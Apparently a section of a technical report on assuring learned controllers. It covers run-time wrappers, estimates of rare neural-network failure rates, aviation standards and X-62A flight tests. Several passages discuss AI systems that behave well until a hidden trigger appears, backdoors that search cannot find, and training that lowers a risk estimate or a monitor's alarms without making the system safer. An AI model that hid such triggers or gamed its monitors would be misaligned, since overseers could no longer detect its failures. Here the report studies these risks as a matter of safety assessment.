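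A wrapper can reduce the amount of testing. If demands, meaning situations where the wrapper must intervene, occur at a rate $r$, and the wrapper fails on each with probability $q$, the system fails at a rate of $rq$. With one demand per 1,000 hours and one wrapper failure per million demands, this is one failure per billion hours. Testers can create the demands themselves, and three million ten-second demands would take about 8,300 hours, or just under a year.

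However, these artificial demands have to resemble the real ones. Waiting for the network to produce three million real demands would again take three billion hours. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 comes with glare that blinds the wrapper's camera, and the artificial demands never include glare. The true failure rate is then at least one per million hours, a thousand times the target, and the tests do not reveal it. A proof about the filter avoids this problem for the filter's logic, but engineers still have to test the sensors and brakes.

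### Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

Knowledge of a network's structure might make it possible to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in testing. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. (The center is a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment.) Suppose a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

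$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Observing such an event directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million. In practice it would take more, because a million samples for each condition give only about a 25% chance of seeing each of the three conditions at least once. But even 100 times as many samples would be a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$.

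The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion makes all three true at once. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not include such an input. Monitors that share a cause of failure have the same problem. To rule it out, someone has to understand how the network and its inputs produce the three conditions, and measuring each condition more precisely would not help.

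The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested some simpler methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token on random inputs, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have found no examples.

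One group of methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs likely to cause the rare event more often than they occur in use, then corrects the estimate for this. For example, suppose a robot meets glare in one run out of 10,000 and fails in 1% of those runs, so it fails in one run per million. A tester could simulate 10,000 runs, half of them with glare, and see about 50 failures. Glare is 5,000 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as only $1/5{,}000$, and the estimate is $50/5{,}000/10{,}000$, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need a million runs to see one failure on average.

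The other group, *activation extrapolation*, used ordinary inputs and extrapolated from the model's activations. The better of its two methods split each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It then combined the first part from each input with the second part from every input, so 10,000 inputs gave 100 million artificial activation vectors. It counted how many of these would have produced the chosen token.

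Importance sampling, which searches for suitable inputs, was more accurate than extrapolating from the activations. The better extrapolation method still helped, but a simpler one did little better than giving the same answer every time.

Such a search can fail, however. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that importance sampling has to find explicit inputs that trigger the behaviour. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input irreversibly, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output would still be easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A planted backdoor could be just as hard to find by searching.

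Learned features may also miss rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the data used to train a sparse autoencoder probably contains none of them. The autoencoder may then lack the features needed to estimate the probability of such inputs. An activation monitor built on the autoencoder's features could miss the same failures.

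### Beating sampling on random networks

A later method calculates the network's typical output without running it on any input. It starts with a description of the inputs, such as independent normal distributions, and works out the resulting averages, variances and higher-order correlations in each layer in turn. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the average output is exactly

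$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically differ from this value by about 0.006. In a deep network the calculation is only approximate, because the number of correlations grows too quickly to keep them all.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies this to simple networks of the kind described at the start of the report, with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the results. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was often slower in practice, because the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimise it for the hardware. The method did even better at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With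 about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples, its error was sometimes under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$. For example, if $N$ is a million, the probability is one in 100 million, and sampling would have only about a 1% chance of observing the event at all.

The broader aim is to do at least as well as sampling on every network. Alignment Research Center calls this the *matching sampling principle*. It is a conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure, no longer than roughly the length of its list of weights, from which an algorithm can estimate its average output as accurately as sampling in about the same time. If $G$ is the estimate, $M$ the network's output and $1/\varepsilon^2$ the number of samples that would take the same time, the condition is

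$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)])^2\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big].$$

The input has two parts, a context $c$ and the rest, $x$. The estimate has to be good on average over many contexts, because an explanation for a single context could contain the answer. The algorithm must also deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If it ran the network on 100 inputs and got 1 each time, it would need a structural reason to assume that the remaining inputs also give 1. This requirement has no formal definition yet.

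The researchers expect such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure than random ones. They also expect computing the explanation alongside training to take about as much time as the training itself. If this worked, an assessor could use a network's internal computation without anyone having to understand the network or the explanation, which could be just as large and incomprehensible.

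### Objections to low-probability estimation

One of the serious published objections to this programme is that the probability of a failure depends on the world as well as the network. Suppose a robot fails only when there is rain, low sun and a person in dark clothing, and each occurs in one run in 1,000. If they were independent, all three would occur together once in a billion runs. But if rain makes each of the others a hundred times more likely, and they are otherwise unrelated, all three occur together once in 100,000 runs. The network's weights may contain no information about how these conditions are related.

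The researchers respond that the estimate only has to be as good as the network's information about its inputs. That might be enough to detect an AI system that is waiting for a particular signal to misbehave, which is their main concern. It is not enough for someone who has to certify a robot, because the number of people hurt depends on the actual failure rate.

The estimate could also be used as a training signal, so that only its direction matters. An attacker would look for kinds of input on which the estimated risk is high, and training would lower the estimate on those inputs. Critics doubt that anyone could describe realistic inputs well enough to do this. Training could also teach the network to lower the estimate without becoming safer, as could penalising an activation monitor's alarms. Some triggers would have almost no probability under any description written in advance. For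 example, an AI system could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody can yet factorise.

Failure rates are even harder to estimate over long interactions. Even for a chatbot given ten random words, it seems hopeless to estimate how often a reply of at least 100 words would end with a particular threat, because so many unlikely sequences of words lead to it. A robot's path likewise depends on hundreds of commands. At ten decisions a second, one failure per billion hours is about three failures per $10^{14}$ decisions, and the decisions are not independent. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, to be much harder than the networks it has handled. A controller also reuses its weights at every step, but its commands act on the plant between steps.

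Critics have also pointed out that the early extrapolation methods lost to importance sampling. The 2026 result partly answers this, but its reported comparison is with plain sampling and covers only random weights. The Alignment Research Center says the calculation relies on random initialisation, and that the correlations it discards can become much more important in a trained network. Extending the calculation to trained networks is an open problem, and the researchers have made only partial progress on a case where training changes just one of two layers. The problem is much further from being solved for a trained controller that takes camera images as input. At present, an assessor could not use these methods to support a claimed failure rate for a robot.

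### How aviation standards treat wrappers

Aviation already has a standard for wrappers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out an architecture, known as F3269, for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring such a function at design time. According to the scope published by the AI Standards Hub, the wrapper's components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

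This moves the burden of proof from the network to the wrapper, which suits a simple filter with a verified fallback. A wrapper that relied on a probe or a learned balancing policy would be much harder to approve, because those parts would need the assurance that the network lacks. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning for the second revision of the standard, whose earlier title covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition is still current, and the Japanese Standards Association's contents list for ASTM's 2026 volume includes it under the same number.

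Rules for the learned components are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2), and its technical scope includes supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

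Many learned controllers raise issues that proposal does not cover. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" (Level 3). In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes Level 3 as automated operation with little or no human intervention in real time. An aircraft that flew itself with a policy trained by trial and error would fall under both additions. The concept paper is guidance for developers and regulators but does not have the force of a regulation.

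SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on its gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The standard could help with wrappers that contain learned parts, such as an obstacle detector, but designers cannot rely on it yet.

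### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force flies learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft and intercept an airborne target. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in one of the recent X-62A experiments. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that a parallel programme put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

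These flights test how the agent, sensors, aircraft and safety rules work together, which simulations can only approximate. According to ADBR, the testers reported no major issues after earlier flights with several algorithms, but they did report some differences from their simulations. Engineers can use each difference to correct the plant model before a safety argument depends on it.

There were far too few flights to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 27 intercepts were free of safety failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in ten intercepts. The aircraft also carries test pilots who can disengage the agent (The Aviationist, 2026). Their presence makes it reasonable to fly an unproven controller, but it also makes the results harder to apply to an uncrewed aircraft. To do so, an assessor would need to know how often the pilots intervened, and whether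 the automatic safety rules would have acted in time if the pilots had not.
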